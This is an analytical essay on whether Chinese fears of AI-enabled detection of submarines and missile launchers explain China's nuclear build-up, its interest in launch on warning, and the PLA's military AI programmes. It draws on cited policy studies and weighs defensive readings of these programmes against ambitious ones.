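The sceptics are right about a quiet submarine in a large sea. Even if AI halves the number of drones needed, the hunter still needs more than 20,000. Their argument is much weaker for a strait, where a few dozen drones might be enough, and for a loud submarine anywhere. The Chinese writers who fear drones mostly worry about them in straits. A submarine that can fire from a bastion doesn't need to pass through a strait, so the JL-3's range may protect China's submarines from drones better than any change to the submarines themselves.

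Following a submarine is also harder than hearing it pass. The power a vehicle needs to move through water rises with roughly the cube of its speed, so doubling its speed drains the battery about eight times as fast. A small drone could not keep up for long with a fast-moving nuclear-powered submarine. AI would let the drone decide which sounds to report, but the drone would normally have to surface to report them by radio. Drones would have to hand over the tracking to aircraft or attack submarines, which would face the PLA's defences in a Chinese bastion.

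An attacker also has to find every armed submarine at sea. If it has an 80% chance of tracking each one, independently of the others, it has a 64% chance of tracking both of two submarines and a 33% chance of tracking all of five. China could therefore improve the odds that at least one escapes by sending more to sea in a crisis, if enough were ready. A single Type 094 that escaped could fire twelve missiles.

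### Quieter submarines and the risk of a mistake

The next generation of Chinese submarines could offset much of what AI adds to submarine detection. The head of US naval intelligence expects the Type 096 and a new attack submarine, the Type 095, to enter service between the late 2020s and the 2030s, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Boosts Output of Advanced Nuclear-Armed Subs, US Navy Says* (2026). He said one of the new vessels could hit "large portions" of the United States from Chinese waters. Some experts think the Type 096 could be as quiet as Russia's newest missile submarines, and American naval researchers have said Russia is helping China with the submarine's propulsion.

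There is also some physical evidence of progress. Satellite images show a pumpjet on the Type 095, as Rahmat (2026) reported in *Satellite image confirms pumpjet propulsor on China's Type 095 SSN*. A pumpjet encloses the blades in a duct and generally makes less noise than an open propeller. This doesn't show that the Type 096 will be equally quiet. But if China did cut its submarines' noise by a factor of a hundred, American software would have to double its sensitivity more than six times to compensate.

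Until then, the Type 094s will carry the whole sea-based deterrent, and the United States and its allies already try to track them. AI can make that tracking cheaper and more continuous, especially at the straits. The capability China fears is therefore most plausible against an older Type 094 that leaves coastal waters, and least plausible against a quiet boat that stays in a defended sea. Instead of finding a submarine, an attacker might also try to cut it off from its commanders. Radio penetrates seawater poorly, so sending an order to a submerged boat is difficult even in peacetime.

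In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), the retired American general Jack Shanahan treats AI that could reliably locate submarines as hypothetical. But a crisis could become dangerous well before anyone had such a system. Zhao described how the United States might follow a Chinese attack submarine that carried only conventional weapons. Chinese missile submarines would probably be operating in the same area, so Chinese commanders might mistake the pursuit for the start of an attack on their nuclear force. Poor communication with the submarines would make that mistake harder to correct.

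## How much of China's nuclear build-up does the worry explain?

China's garrisoned launchers and older submarines would be vulnerable even if the United States had no AI. Most of what China has built since 2020 therefore makes sense as a response to accurate missiles and missile defences, which worried Chinese strategists long before AI did. The timing also suggests that AI played little part at the start of the build-up. China's leaders seem to have decided on a much larger force in about 2015 or 2016, before Chinese experts began writing about AI and the second strike in about 2018. Fear of AI may still have influenced later stages of the build-up.

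### What China has built, and against what

Since 2020 China has built about 320 silos for solid-fuel missiles in three desert fields. It is also more than doubling its silos for the older liquid-fuel DF-5 (Korda 2026, *The Pentagon’s (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*). Having so many silos raises the number of warheads an attacker needs, though silos do nothing to prevent detection. Aiming two warheads at each of the 320 would take 640, more than a third of the strategic warheads the United States has deployed. Unless the attacker knew which silos were empty, it would need all 640 even if only 100 silos held missiles.

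Accurate American nuclear missiles are enough to explain the silos. AI might have strengthened the case for them indirectly, since a planner who expected American sensors to find mobile launchers would rely less on hiding and more on numbers. It could also make the silos less useful, because software trained on years of satellite images might be able to tell full silos from empty ones. But China kept adding mobile launchers in the same years, which its planners would have had little reason to do if they thought hiding no longer worked.

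The Pentagon's latest estimates show about 50 more launchers for intercontinental missiles and 50 more for intermediate-range ones, though Korda notes that some may be unfinished. More mobile launchers would give American sensors more targets to find, so a fear of detection explains them better than it explains silos. That fear is much older than AI, and it originally led China to adopt mobile launchers. According to Kristensen and colleagues, the intermediate-range DF-26 appears to have completely replaced the older DF-21 in the nuclear role. The fear explains the DF-26 less well, because the missile cannot reach the continental United States and China would want it mainly for a war in Asia.

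*China is building launch pads near its nuclear missile silos* (Torode, Chen and Kawoosa, May 2026) reported that satellite images showed a large network of new military sites around the silos. If the launch pads are for mobile launchers, an attacker will have more places to watch and hit.

Jamming is a more direct answer to the fear of being found. China is probably developing jammers to disrupt radar-imaging satellites, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025). AI makes the images from these satellites much quicker to search. But the satellites threatened mobile launchers before AI could help search their images, and China would also want to hide its ships, aircraft and air defences from them.

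China has also built a system to warn of incoming missiles, which it lacked for decades. *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (Cheng, 2025) counts three warning satellites and lists five sites with large ground radars. The Pentagon thinks China probably added two more satellites in 2024 and early 2025. The satellites detect a missile's hot exhaust soon after launch, and the radars can detect the missile later from thousands of kilometres away.

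This system protects against a fast attack with ballistic missiles, whether the attacker found its targets with AI or with spies. It would be much less useful against the drones that worry Chinese writers on AI. The Jamestown Foundation points out that even cruise missiles and bombers give off much less heat than a ballistic missile. PLA researchers treat finding cruise missiles and bombers as a task for air and missile defence.

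### Which came first

| Date | Nuclear forces | Chinese writing on AI and the second strike |
|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | Xi calls for a "powerful" missile force; a PLA textbook discusses launch on warning | – |
| 2015–16 | A white paper calls for better early warning; Xi creates the Rocket Force; leaders set the scale of the new force | – |
| 2018 | Xi tells the navy to expand its nuclear forces massively | Early articles; the Beijing workshop on AI and nuclear risk |
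| 2020–21 | China builds the silo fields; Xi orders faster work on strategic deterrence | Articles on tracking, cyberattack and drone swarms |
| 2022 | Xi promises a "powerful strategic deterrent capability system" | Zhang Dongdong's article on AI and strategic stability |
| 2024–25 | The PLA fires several intercontinental missiles in quick succession; China adds warning satellites | Ding and Jiang's article |

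Zhang dates the decision on the scale of the new force to Xi's military reforms of 2015–16. Zhao points to much the same period, citing a 2014 article by a professor at the missile force's command college as a sign that the leadership was already considering important changes. In 2016 Xi visited the headquarters of the new Rocket Force and told it to "expedite the pace of development", which Zhao considers a likely milestone. Zhang and Zhao disagree about why China is building up, so their agreement on the dates is useful.

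Secret studies of AI could have circulated before the public articles. But the Pentagon began Project Maven only in 2017, so American use of machine learning to search military imagery had barely started when China's leaders chose the scale of their force. They could well have feared better satellites in 2015, but AI would have been a small part of that fear.

Interest in launch on warning is also older. Besides the 2013 textbook and the 2015 white paper, Cheng cites a series of technical papers on it by researchers at the Rocket Force's engineering university, the first from December 2016.

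Worry about AI could have had more influence on the decisions of 2020–22. In autumn 2020, the Communist Party's proposal for the next five-year plan called for "high-level strategic deterrent" systems, and in March 2021 Xi told the military to "accelerate" their construction. Zhao attributes the change to the collapse in relations with the West. In 2020 the Ministry of State Security reportedly warned that China faced its worst international environment since 1989 and should prepare for armed confrontation with the United States. The instructions Zhao quotes do not mention AI or the tracking of missiles. AI may have been one of Xi's reasons for haste, but fear of war is enough to explain the timing.

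### Survival, status and Taiwan

If China is mainly trying to protect its ability to retaliate, the size of the build-up is less surprising. Zhang argues that after 2011 Chinese leaders came to see the United States as their main adversary, but the force they had inherited was built against the Soviet Union. They therefore needed a much larger force to meet the same standard, especially once American counterforce capabilities and missile defences had improved. Zhang expects the eventual size of the force to depend heavily on what the United States builds.

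This explanation doesn't require China to match the American arsenal. *PRC Writings on Strategic Deterrence* (2023), a study by the American research organisation CNA, describes a Chinese idea of "asymmetric strategic stability", in which two unequal powers are both safe from a first strike because neither can prevent retaliation. In its 2022 report, the Pentagon projected that China would have 1,500 warheads by 2035, a projection it has not repeated since. Even that many would be less than half of today's American stockpile.

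*The Dynamics of an Entangled Security Dilemma* (Fravel, Hiim and Trøan, 2023) found growing concern in Chinese-language writings that American non-nuclear capabilities threaten China's nuclear forces. Chinese writers also feared that the United States might use a few low-yield nuclear weapons in a regional war, partly because the conventional balance in the region had shifted. The paper found little evidence of a new nuclear strategy, but it found that China was changing its forces to protect its second strike. Some of those changes involved conventional weapons, including cyber, electronic and anti-satellite weapons that could disrupt American missile defence. AI-enabled sensing fits easily into this account as a later addition to the list of threats.

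Zhao doubts that threats to the deterrent were the main cause of the build-up. American capabilities improved gradually, he argues, and China did not respond with a rapid build-up when President Reagan announced his missile shield in 1983 or when the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. Silos are also a poor answer to missile defence, since China could instead have invested in better decoys, manoeuvring missiles or new flight paths. Shortly before foreigners discovered the silos, senior Chinese experts, some of them military, had argued that China's deterrent was still largely credible. When the news came out, state media dismissed the silos as windmills, although Beijing could have blamed American weapons.

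Zhang's account explains why 1983 and 2002 were different, since China did not yet regard the United States as its main adversary. The point about silos is a weaker objection to fear of a first strike as an explanation than to fear of missile defence, and Zhao accepts that silos may be particularly useful for preventing a disarming attack. The experts' confidence is a stronger objection. If specialists who followed American technology closely thought that modest improvements would be enough, AI had probably not convinced many of them that the deterrent was about to fail.

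Zhao proposes that Xi wanted a larger arsenal to change how Washington treats China. Xi expected American hostility to grow as China caught up, and he seems to believe that an impressive nuclear force would persuade the United States to accept China's rise. In 2016 he called nuclear weapons a "strategic pillar" of China's great-power status. Earlier leaders had said similar things, including Deng, who claimed in 1988 that without nuclear weapons and satellites China could not have been called a major power with significant influence. On this view, Xi would have wanted more warheads even if nobody could find China's launchers.

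China might also want a stronger nuclear force to keep the United States out of a war over Taiwan. If Washington were certain that China could retaliate, American nuclear threats would be less credible, and the two sides would be more likely to fight with conventional forces close to China's coast. The U.S. Department of Defense thinks that, besides deterring nuclear attack, China's nuclear weapons are probably increasingly meant to deter or limit outside involvement in a conventional conflict. *China's Nuclear Forces* (2021), a report to Congress by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, warned that a larger arsenal could also help China coerce other states. In *The Challenge of a Rising, Nuclear-Armed China*, Ellis (2025) accepts that China's posture looked purely defensive for decades but lists changes since the late 2010s that have alarmed Washington.

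The think tank Defense Priorities also puts Taiwan at the centre of its explanation, but argues that China is trying to avoid American coercion. The same missiles could shield an invasion or stop the United States from using nuclear threats to settle a conflict that neither side had planned.

Logan and Saunders (2023) tried to separate such motives in *Discerning the Drivers of China's Nuclear Force Development* by working out what forces China would probably build if each of six explanations were true. They also looked for other signs, such as changes in doctrine and sensitivity to American policy. They found strong evidence for three explanations: securing the second strike, shielding China from nuclear threats and intervention in a regional war, and gaining great-power status. They found weak support for bargaining between Chinese institutions, and the least for preparing to use nuclear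 weapons on the battlefield and seeking nuclear superiority.

Some later evidence makes battlefield use seem less far-fetched. Logan and Saunders wrote that deploying low-yield weapons would signal a significant shift in Chinese thinking. The Pentagon now says that China is probably pursuing warheads below 10 kilotons, and that the DF-26 missile would be well suited to carry them. Such weapons would add little to China's ability to retaliate against American cities. But Cheng notes that American intelligence agencies worried for four decades about Chinese tactical nuclear weapons that did not appear, so the Pentagon's assessment deserves some caution.

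Producing new plutonium for a much larger arsenal would also make survival alone a less convincing explanation for China's build-up. Kristensen and colleagues think China's existing material could support about 1,000 warheads, but that adding more than 1,000 warheads by 2035 would require new production. By some estimates, two reactors under construction in Fujian could yield over 330 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium a year. China says the reactors are civilian, and some experts consider them an inefficient source of material for weapons.

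The three best-supported explanations for the build-up are all compatible with worry about AI. Missiles that an enemy could find and destroy would not guarantee retaliation, discourage intervention over Taiwan or do much for China's status. Xi could therefore care about AI-enabled sensing whichever motive mattered most to him, so the number of new missiles does not show how much he cares about it. The Arms Control Association's *The Unknowns About China’s Nuclear Modernization Program* reaches a similar conclusion about the build-up as a whole, finding that the visible changes do not clearly establish what arsenal China ultimately wants, or why.

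### Launch on warning

Launch on warning means firing in retaliation once an incoming attack is detected, before it lands. It would save missiles that hardened silos could not protect. Suppose China has 100 armed missiles in silos and an American strike would destroy 90 of them. If China launches in time, all 100 escape. Even if an attacker thinks China has only a one-in-four chance of doing so, it has to expect about 33 missiles to survive on average, instead of 10.

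China seems close to being able to launch on warning. According to Logan and Saunders (2025), in *Implications of a PRC Shift to a Launch-on-Warning Nuclear Posture*, it has what a basic version requires: warning systems, missiles ready to fire at short notice, and a command system fast enough to connect them. In December 2024 the PLA fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession from a training centre. The Pentagon had noted a similar test in September 2023, according to the Arms Control Association's *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity*. The Pentagon also thinks the missiles in the new silos are very likely meant for launch on warning.

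Logan and Saunders found no apparent shift to a launch-on-warning posture, while Cheng thinks China is probably adopting one. China is thought to store nearly all its warheads separately from its missiles, and a missile can't be used to launch on warning until it has a warhead. Kristensen and colleagues doubt that Xi would hand warheads to the military in normal times, given that he has purged military leaders, including commanders of the Rocket Force. China may therefore be preparing an option for a crisis, when it would arm the missiles and wait for warning of an attack, rather than a force that is ready every day.

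Chinese specialists have disagreed about whether launching on warning is compatible with no first use. The 2013 textbook says it is, but Fu Cong, a former head of arms control at the foreign ministry, said it would violate the policy and called on all nuclear states to abandon the practice.

China's leaders would have very little time to decide. Chinese satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes. If the missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, that leaves about 26. A submarine missile that arrives in 14 minutes would leave about ten, and China would still have to confirm the attack, send the order and fire. If those steps took seven minutes, Xi would have three minutes to decide whether to start what might be an unnecessary nuclear war. Cheng quotes a similar estimate from Hans Kristensen of only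 a couple of minutes.

A country that plans to absorb an attack before replying can wait out a false alarm, but one that launches on warning could respond to a false alarm with missiles it cannot recall. If American AI made Chinese leaders less confident that their missiles would survive an attack, the leaders would have more reason to fire early and to believe an alarm.

A conventional war would make alarms harder to judge. Acton (2018) warned that the United States might attack radars or communications that serve both nuclear and conventional forces, which the other side might take for the start of an attack on its nuclear weapons. He thought cyber operations could be especially risky and China seemed particularly concerned about them. China's new warning systems would give it more information before a nuclear attack, but losing them during a war over Taiwan could be terrifying.

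### AI and false alarms

The United States guards against false alarms with "dual phenomenology", which requires two different kinds of sensor, usually a heat-detecting satellite and a radar, to both detect the attack. If satellites and radars each produced one ten-minute false alarm a year, and their errors were unrelated, the two alarms would overlap only about once in 26,000 years.

China has both kinds of sensor, but it is unclear whether it requires both to agree. Korda thinks the Pentagon's description suggests a system similar to the American and Russian ones. The Jamestown Foundation is more doubtful, because Chinese engineers have worked on combining data from different sensors into a single judgement, sometimes with AI. Both could be right, since China might have two independent sensors but feed their data to software that lets one outweigh the other. In the example above, a convincing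 false signal from the satellites could then raise the alarm every year, even if the radars detected nothing.

Combining data from several sensors can reduce random errors, speed up detection and keep the system working if one sensor fails. In papers from 2017 and 2018, PLA-affiliated researchers used neural networks to identify ballistic missiles from combined data, so Chinese engineers were applying AI to missile warning before most Chinese scholars had written about AI as a threat to the deterrent. Their work fits the hope among some Chinese writers that AI will make warning more reliable.

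The sensitivity of an early-warning system matters as much as its software. A more sensitive system misses fewer attacks but raises more false alarms. A 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI, cited by Jamestown, found that Chinese writers worried mainly about missed detections, an emphasis American military analysts did not share. The preference for avoiding missed detections is understandable in a country that fears losing its missiles on the ground, but launch on warning makes it dangerous. Jamestown also notes that, more recently, a Rocket Force research director won praise for removing security measures that slowed command and control.

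Chinese experts do discuss the danger of false alarms. In 2021 a writer in *PLA Daily* cited false alarms from 1980 and 1983 to argue against automated retaliation. Zhou Bo, a retired PLA senior colonel, warned in 2024 that false alarms would become more likely if the major powers all raised the readiness of their nuclear forces. Jamestown took this as indirect criticism of China's own policy. Engineers have proposed technical remedies, such as comparing several radar scans before raising an alarm and identifying natural heat sources that can trigger a false satellite warning. Jamestown found few proposals for political safeguards or rules that would slow a launch.

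Researchers at two Chinese military institutes warned in a 2026 study that AI could magnify false data, a useful corrective to the optimism about AI in warning systems. A program that combines data from several sensors might report an attack with high confidence because of one bad reading, and officers with only three minutes would have little chance to find the error. Xi and Biden agreed that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons, but this does not solve the problem, since the person in control may have only the program's output to rely on.

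China could use AI without giving up independent checks. One program could assess the satellite data and another the radar data, each without access to the other's result, and officers could report both results to the leadership. Jamestown lists such separate assessments among the signs that would suggest China was taking false alarms more seriously, but found few of these signs in Chinese military writing.

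## Does the worry support a defensive reading of China's military AI?

The worry supports a defensive reading of only part of China's military AI. China has good reason to use AI to protect its missiles and submarines, and the PLA is working on several tools that could help. But most of the PLA's visible AI research is about fighting a conventional war faster, and some of its projects could eventually threaten American missile submarines.

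### From fear to motive

The argument for the defensive reading is that Chinese experts fear American AI will weaken China's nuclear deterrent, and some of the PLA's AI work would help protect that deterrent. To that extent, the argument goes, the PLA's AI is defensive.

The first step is sound for the experts, though they may not speak for the leaders and officers who choose AI projects.

The second step is also true, but it concerns what a tool can do, not why the PLA wanted it. Software that steers a missile around interceptors would help China retaliate after a nuclear attack, but it would also help a conventional missile hit an American air base on Guam. Showing that the PLA sought the software because it feared for its deterrent would require evidence such as an order or a budget request that gave this reason.

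The worry supports a defensive reading only to the extent that China's military AI work protects its nuclear deterrent. If, for example, a tenth of the PLA's AI work does this, that tenth is defensive in this sense, but the purpose of the rest remains open. People who hold the defensive reading make the larger claim that China is developing military AI mainly for security, not dominance, and to support it they need to know what the rest of the work is for.

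Fear is also weak evidence of motive because an ambitious government would feel it too. A China that wanted to dominate Asia would still need missiles that could survive an attack. Suppose an analyst initially considers the defensive reading and a more ambitious one equally likely. She thinks there is a 95% chance that Chinese experts would write worried articles if China's aims are defensive, and an 85% chance if they are ambitious. Finding such articles should raise her confidence in the defensive reading only from 50% to about 53%. These figures are invented, but the articles would be much stronger evidence only if an ambitious China were much less likely to produce them, and there is no obvious reason to expect that.

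### What the PLA is building

The most detailed public evidence comes from the PLA's own requests to companies. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), draws on more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. RAND's *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 100 journal and news articles from January 2024 to July 2025.

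Some of the PLA's work would clearly help China retaliate. Saalman cites a report that the Air Force Early Warning Academy has used AI to predict the course of hypersonic gliders, which are harder to track than ordinary warheads because they manoeuvre. China's own gliders may use AI to get past interceptors. Chinese researchers are also using AI to plan missile flight paths and recognise radar jamming.

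However, the evidence that China's nuclear missiles already use AI is thin. Saalman describes what AI could improve in several of the weapons she lists, not what it does in them now. She also notes that China's two submarine-launched missiles, the JL-2 and JL-3, do not appear in Chinese discussions of AI.

The PLA has asked for software to detect intruders and back doors in its networks. It also wants to test whether encryption methods could withstand attack by quantum computers. Such tools could protect nuclear command, though any modern military would want them for its ordinary networks too.

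Hiding launchers from image-recognition software is the protective task most specific to the fear of AI, but little public evidence of it has appeared. Probasco and colleagues describe a request for software that can detect camouflaged people, but none for camouflage or decoys that could fool such software. They also describe no request whose stated purpose is to protect nuclear forces. This is only weak evidence against the defensive reading, because they had no access to classified documents and concentrated on sensing, command and communications. The PLA is also unlikely to tell commercial bidders how it hides its missiles.

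AI work for conventional war is much easier to find. Wang and colleagues concluded that the vast majority of the PLA's AI research focused on weapons, making weapons work together, and "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to destroying it. Two writers from an air defence brigade in the Eastern Theater Command, which faces Taiwan, described software that would publish a live list of targets and assign each one to a suitable weapon, much as a ride-hailing app assigns drivers. In January 2026, state television reported that researchers at the National University of Defense Technology were testing software that lets one operator control more than 200 drones.

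The PLA has requested AI for many other tasks, including forecasting political crises, recognising faces at the gates of its bases and making deepfakes. It is also adopting commercial language models, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*.

It is unclear how much of this works. Wang and colleagues found many reports of PLA units using AI to manage supplies, but only conceptual discussion of using it to speed up combat decisions.

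Other projects could weaken another country's deterrent. The most important are aimed at submarines, but some of the satellite work could also have this effect. The PLA has asked for algorithms to calculate satellites' orbits precisely, and for ways to observe satellites in higher orbits from lower ones. If China could disrupt the American radar satellites that search for launchers, its missiles would be safer. But the United States also relies on satellites in high orbits to warn it of a nuclear attack, and the ability to disable those would threaten the American deterrent. Probasco and colleagues caution that the space requests are short and that the Chinese word for "target" can simply mean an object.

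### How much of the work protects the deterrent?

Nobody outside the Chinese system can reliably say what percentage of China's military AI work is meant to protect its nuclear forces. Probasco and colleagues chose not to count requests by military task because many were vague or served several tasks. Wang and colleagues compared research on weapons with research on logistics but did not separate nuclear from conventional uses. Their 16 journals include some from the air force's and navy's engineering universities but none from the Rocket Force, whose researchers would have the most reason to write about protecting nuclear missiles.

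Even with complete access to the documents, analysts would have to decide how to classify projects with more than one use. Suppose that, of 100 projects, 5 could serve only to protect the deterrent, 60 could protect it but also serve other purposes, and 35 could not protect it. The protective share is 5% if an analyst counts only the first group and 65% if she adds the second, so people who disagree about China's motives could cite the same list.

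A count of documents would also be a poor measure of spending, because a request for one small algorithm would count as much as a request for a network of seabed sensors. Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapons, and most of the requests involved small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months. In a separate study of 2,857 AI contracts that the PLA awarded in the same two years, CSET found that only 338 of the 1,560 winning organisations it identified had won more than one contract.

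The PLA appears to be trying many things cheaply. The most sensitive nuclear work probably goes through classified channels to established defence companies, so it could be large without showing up in either dataset. The public evidence can support a claim that conventional uses dominate the PLA's open research, but not a similar claim about all of China's spending on military AI.

### The search for American submarines

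American attack submarines carry conventional weapons and would be among China's most dangerous opponents in a war over Taiwan. The Ohio-class submarines carry nuclear missiles and are the part of the American deterrent most likely to survive a first strike. Software that learns to recognise one kind could learn to recognise the other if it had suitable recordings.

Probasco and colleagues found many PLA requests for help in locating undersea targets. The PLA wants AI to identify submarines from sonar data, clarify faint sounds, guide torpedoes and create three-dimensional images of small underwater objects. It also wants to map the ocean's background noise, saltiness and temperature layers, all of which affect how sound travels. One request was for a global system that would use satellite measurements of the sea's height and surface temperature. Such data would help China find foreign submarines,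 but it would also show Chinese captains where to hide their own.

CSET's *Harnessed Lightning* had already found in 2021 that PLA units and laboratories were concentrating on undersea drones and surveillance, an area in which the United States had long been ahead. Clark (2025) describes the "Underwater Great Wall", a network of seabed microphones, buoys and drones that a state shipbuilder unveiled in 2015. The network monitors important passages in the South China Sea and sends data to naval command centres on Hainan, where the Longpo submarine base is located.

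China's geography gives it a defensive reason to build such a network. Kirchberger (2023) told a US congressional commission that China's undersea research was an attempt to make up for shallow, crowded coastal waters and monitored exits to the open ocean. Horowitz (2026) told the same commission that China saw both vulnerability and opportunity under the sea. China depends on shipping for energy and trade, but it could also make American operations much harder by improving its submarines and its ability to find other countries' submarines.

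An August 2025 study by a team at the China Helicopter Research and Development Institute described an AI system that could combine data from several kinds of sensor and hunt even very quiet submarines. Chen's *AI could cut submarines' survival chance to 5%* reported that the system could reduce a submarine's chance of survival to that level. The 5% figure comes from simulations, according to Army Recognition's *China claims artificial intelligence breakthrough threatening the stealth of US nuclear submarines*. The German broadcaster DW suggested that the claim might be best understood as psychological warfare.

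Even if the figure were right, China would not have a disarming capability. Suppose eight Ohio-class submarines were at sea and China had a 95% chance of tracking each one, independently. It would have about a 66% chance of tracking all eight. If its chance of tracking each submarine were 50%, its chance of tracking all eight would fall to one in 256. A single missed submarine could carry about 20 missiles, most with several warheads. American land-based missiles and bombers would complicate an attack further.

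China is also starting from well behind. According to CSIS's *Building Undersea Power*, most scholars judge the Chinese navy to be far weaker than Western navies at undersea warfare, although it has begun to correct its weaknesses. Kirchberger likewise thinks the technological gap with the United States has been large but is shrinking.

The location of China's sensors is better evidence of its purpose than the software is. American missile submarines can hit China from thousands of kilometres away, so microphones near Hainan or in the Luzon Strait would mostly pick up other vessels, including the attack submarines that might follow Chinese missile submarines. Finding those attack submarines would protect China's deterrent, but it would also help China blockade or invade Taiwan. A network that covered the open Pacific would be much harder to explain as protection for Chinese submarines in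 coastal waters. Yuan quotes a recent study according to which China eventually aims to track American submarines around the world. If that is correct, a defensive reading based on the nuclear worry can't fully explain the search.

### The case for the weaker side

Supporters of the defensive reading can point out that China's arsenal is a fraction of the size of the American one, its missile submarines are noisy, and American forces operate close to its coast. The Maritime Executive's *China Is Preparing to Counter U.S. Submarine Surveillance System* summarises an unusually candid article in which Chinese writers described an American system of sensors on land, at sea, in the air and in space that surrounds China's nearby waters. A government in that position would want to find the submarines and drones watching its fleet even if it did not want to dominate anyone.

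Chinese experts also proposed some of the measures that the PLA is now pursuing. In a 2018 report, Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng suggested that a country could protect its retaliatory forces by attacking the enemy's detection equipment, deceiving its commanders, or using neural networks to generate misleading data. In 2021, CSET found that the PLA was investing more in ways to jam and blind American sensors. More recently, the PLA has asked for AI to detect and interfere with satellite communications. These purchases fit the idea that the fear influenced planners, but an army preparing for a conventional war would want the same equipment.

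China may also see much of the PLA's conventional AI as defensive. Researchers at the National University of Defense Technology, whom Wang and colleagues cite, warned that autonomous weapons would make it easier for a "hegemonic country" to intervene in regional conflicts, since fewer of its soldiers would be at risk. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, which reviewed 59 Chinese articles from 2020 to 2022, found that many defence experts also worried that the PLA was slower than the US military to develop and field AI. A country that believes it is behind has a reason to speed up whether its aims are defensive or offensive.

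Critics can answer that most of this AI is for conventional war and so has little to do with the second strike. Supporters can fairly reply that conventional forces protect nuclear ones. Warships guard the waters where missile submarines patrol, and air defences make it harder for drones to search for launchers. But by the same reasoning almost any Chinese weapon would be defensive, including those China would use to invade Taiwan. Supporters could still argue that Beijing regards a war over Taiwan as defensive, but that argument rests on China's territorial claims rather than its nuclear worries.

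Chinese texts also express an ambition to get ahead. Yuan finds the phrase "overtaking on a curve" in Chinese writing on military AI, where it expresses the hope that a change in technology will let China pass the United States. The experts in CSET's 59 articles saw AI as a chance to catch up with or surpass the US military, though many also worried about being behind. A professor at the National University of Defense Technology went further in 2025, writing of "a new generational gap" between the PLA and the armed forces of developed countries.

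Some of this language is a slogan that helps researchers win attention and money, and a government might want to overtake a stronger rival simply to feel safe. But a much weaker country can have a secure second strike, so China's need for one does not explain the wish for a generational lead.

Fear and ambition can coexist. In his report to the Communist Party's congress in 2022, Xi called for a powerful strategic deterrent and for faster development of unmanned, intelligent combat forces in the same passage. A supporter of the defensive reading can reasonably say that general statements of ambition do not reveal the purpose of a particular project, but neither do general statements of fear.

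### The security dilemma

Washington and Beijing could both be honest about their fears and still make each other less safe. The American political scientist Robert Jervis explained how in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978). A government can't be sure what another intends, so it prepares for the worst. Its preparations then frighten the other government, which arms in turn, even if neither wants a war.

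Jervis argued that the danger depends on whether attacking is easier than defending, and on whether weapons for attack look different from weapons for defence. If they look different, a government that only wants to protect itself can buy defensive weapons, and its neighbours can see that it has done so. If they look the same, a peaceful government may buy the same equipment as an aggressive one, so it cannot prove its good intentions by what it buys.

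Nuclear weapons reverse the usual meanings of "offensive" and "defensive". In Jervis's terms, a missile that can survive an attack is defensive because it helps keep both sides from striking first. A sensor that finds the other side's missiles, or an interceptor that stops them, is offensive because it weakens retaliation. By this standard, AI that helps a Chinese launcher hide is defensive, but AI that finds an Ohio-class submarine is offensive, even if China developed both out of fear.

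Much of China's military AI lies between these two cases. A sonar program near Hainan can warn a Chinese missile submarine that an American attack submarine is following it. The navy could later install the same program on ships or drones in the central Pacific, and American satellites, which can spot a tank or a missile silo, would not detect the change. As Ding and Jiang pointed out, software is hard to count and quick to change. AI therefore makes it harder for China to reassure others, even when it wants only to protect itself.

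Ships, seabed cables and large drones are easier to observe than software, and they can show where China is using it. Some ambiguity about their purpose would remain. China's navy has "dramatically increased" submarine production, according to the American admiral quoted by Bloomberg Government. One of the new types, the Type 095 attack submarine, could escort Chinese missile submarines or hunt American ones.

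American analysts have already proposed a response. Probasco and colleagues advise Washington to invest in deception, ways to defeat Chinese sensors, and systems that can keep working under attack. Ding and Jiang gave Beijing much the same advice about American AI. Chen and Zhu had already warned in 2018 that protective measures could deepen the security dilemma and lead to accidental escalation.

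The same argument from fear can be made for the United States. American experts fear Chinese sensors, and some American AI would help protect American submarines, so American military AI is, to that extent, defensive. Few people in Beijing would accept this as proof that the United States does not seek dominance, and the Chinese version of the argument should not persuade Washington by itself either.

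### What each reading predicts

Better evidence would come from choices that a defensive China and an ambitious China would make differently. The table compares the defensive reading with two rivals. On the regional-war reading, China mainly wants AI to help it win a conventional war near its coast, especially over Taiwan. On the dominance reading, it wants to surpass the United States worldwide and eventually put American nuclear forces at risk.

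| | Defensive reading | Regional-war reading | Dominance reading | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | Mostly warning, hiding and secure command | Mostly targeting, drones and logistics | Large sums for global sensing and weapons to match | Open research fits regional war best; classified spending is unknown |
| Deployments | Sensors around missile bases and submarine patrol areas | Forces around Taiwan and nearby straits | Sensors and submarine hunters across the Pacific | Clark places the known seabed network in the South China Sea; a study that Yuan quotes describes a global aim |
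| Secrecy | Hides locations but shows that the force can survive | Hides war plans but advertises some weapons | Hides breakthroughs until they are ready | Mixed, and compatible with all three |
| Response to US restraint | Slows the matching Chinese work | Changes little unless Washington steps back from Taiwan | Presses ahead | No real test yet |
| Interest in limits | Accepts limits on tracking nuclear forces, including its own tracking | Accepts nuclear limits but protects conventional AI | Favours vague rules or limits that bind mainly others | Supports human control in general terms; has not endorsed two international declarations |

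Secrecy is the least useful test of whether China's military AI is defensive. *China's Submarine Industrial Base* (Kirchberger, 2023) describes a government that guards its submarine technology while also advertising successes and spreading disinformation about its progress. The PLA's requests to companies are surprisingly open and specific, but Probasco and colleagues think the openness is partly a way to reach new suppliers, and they report that the requests are no longer online. A defensive government and an aggressive one would both have reasons to behave like this.

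China's response to American restraint would be much more informative, but the United States has not offered the kind of restraint that would test whether China would slow down in return. It is expanding its missile defences and preparing satellites to track moving vehicles.

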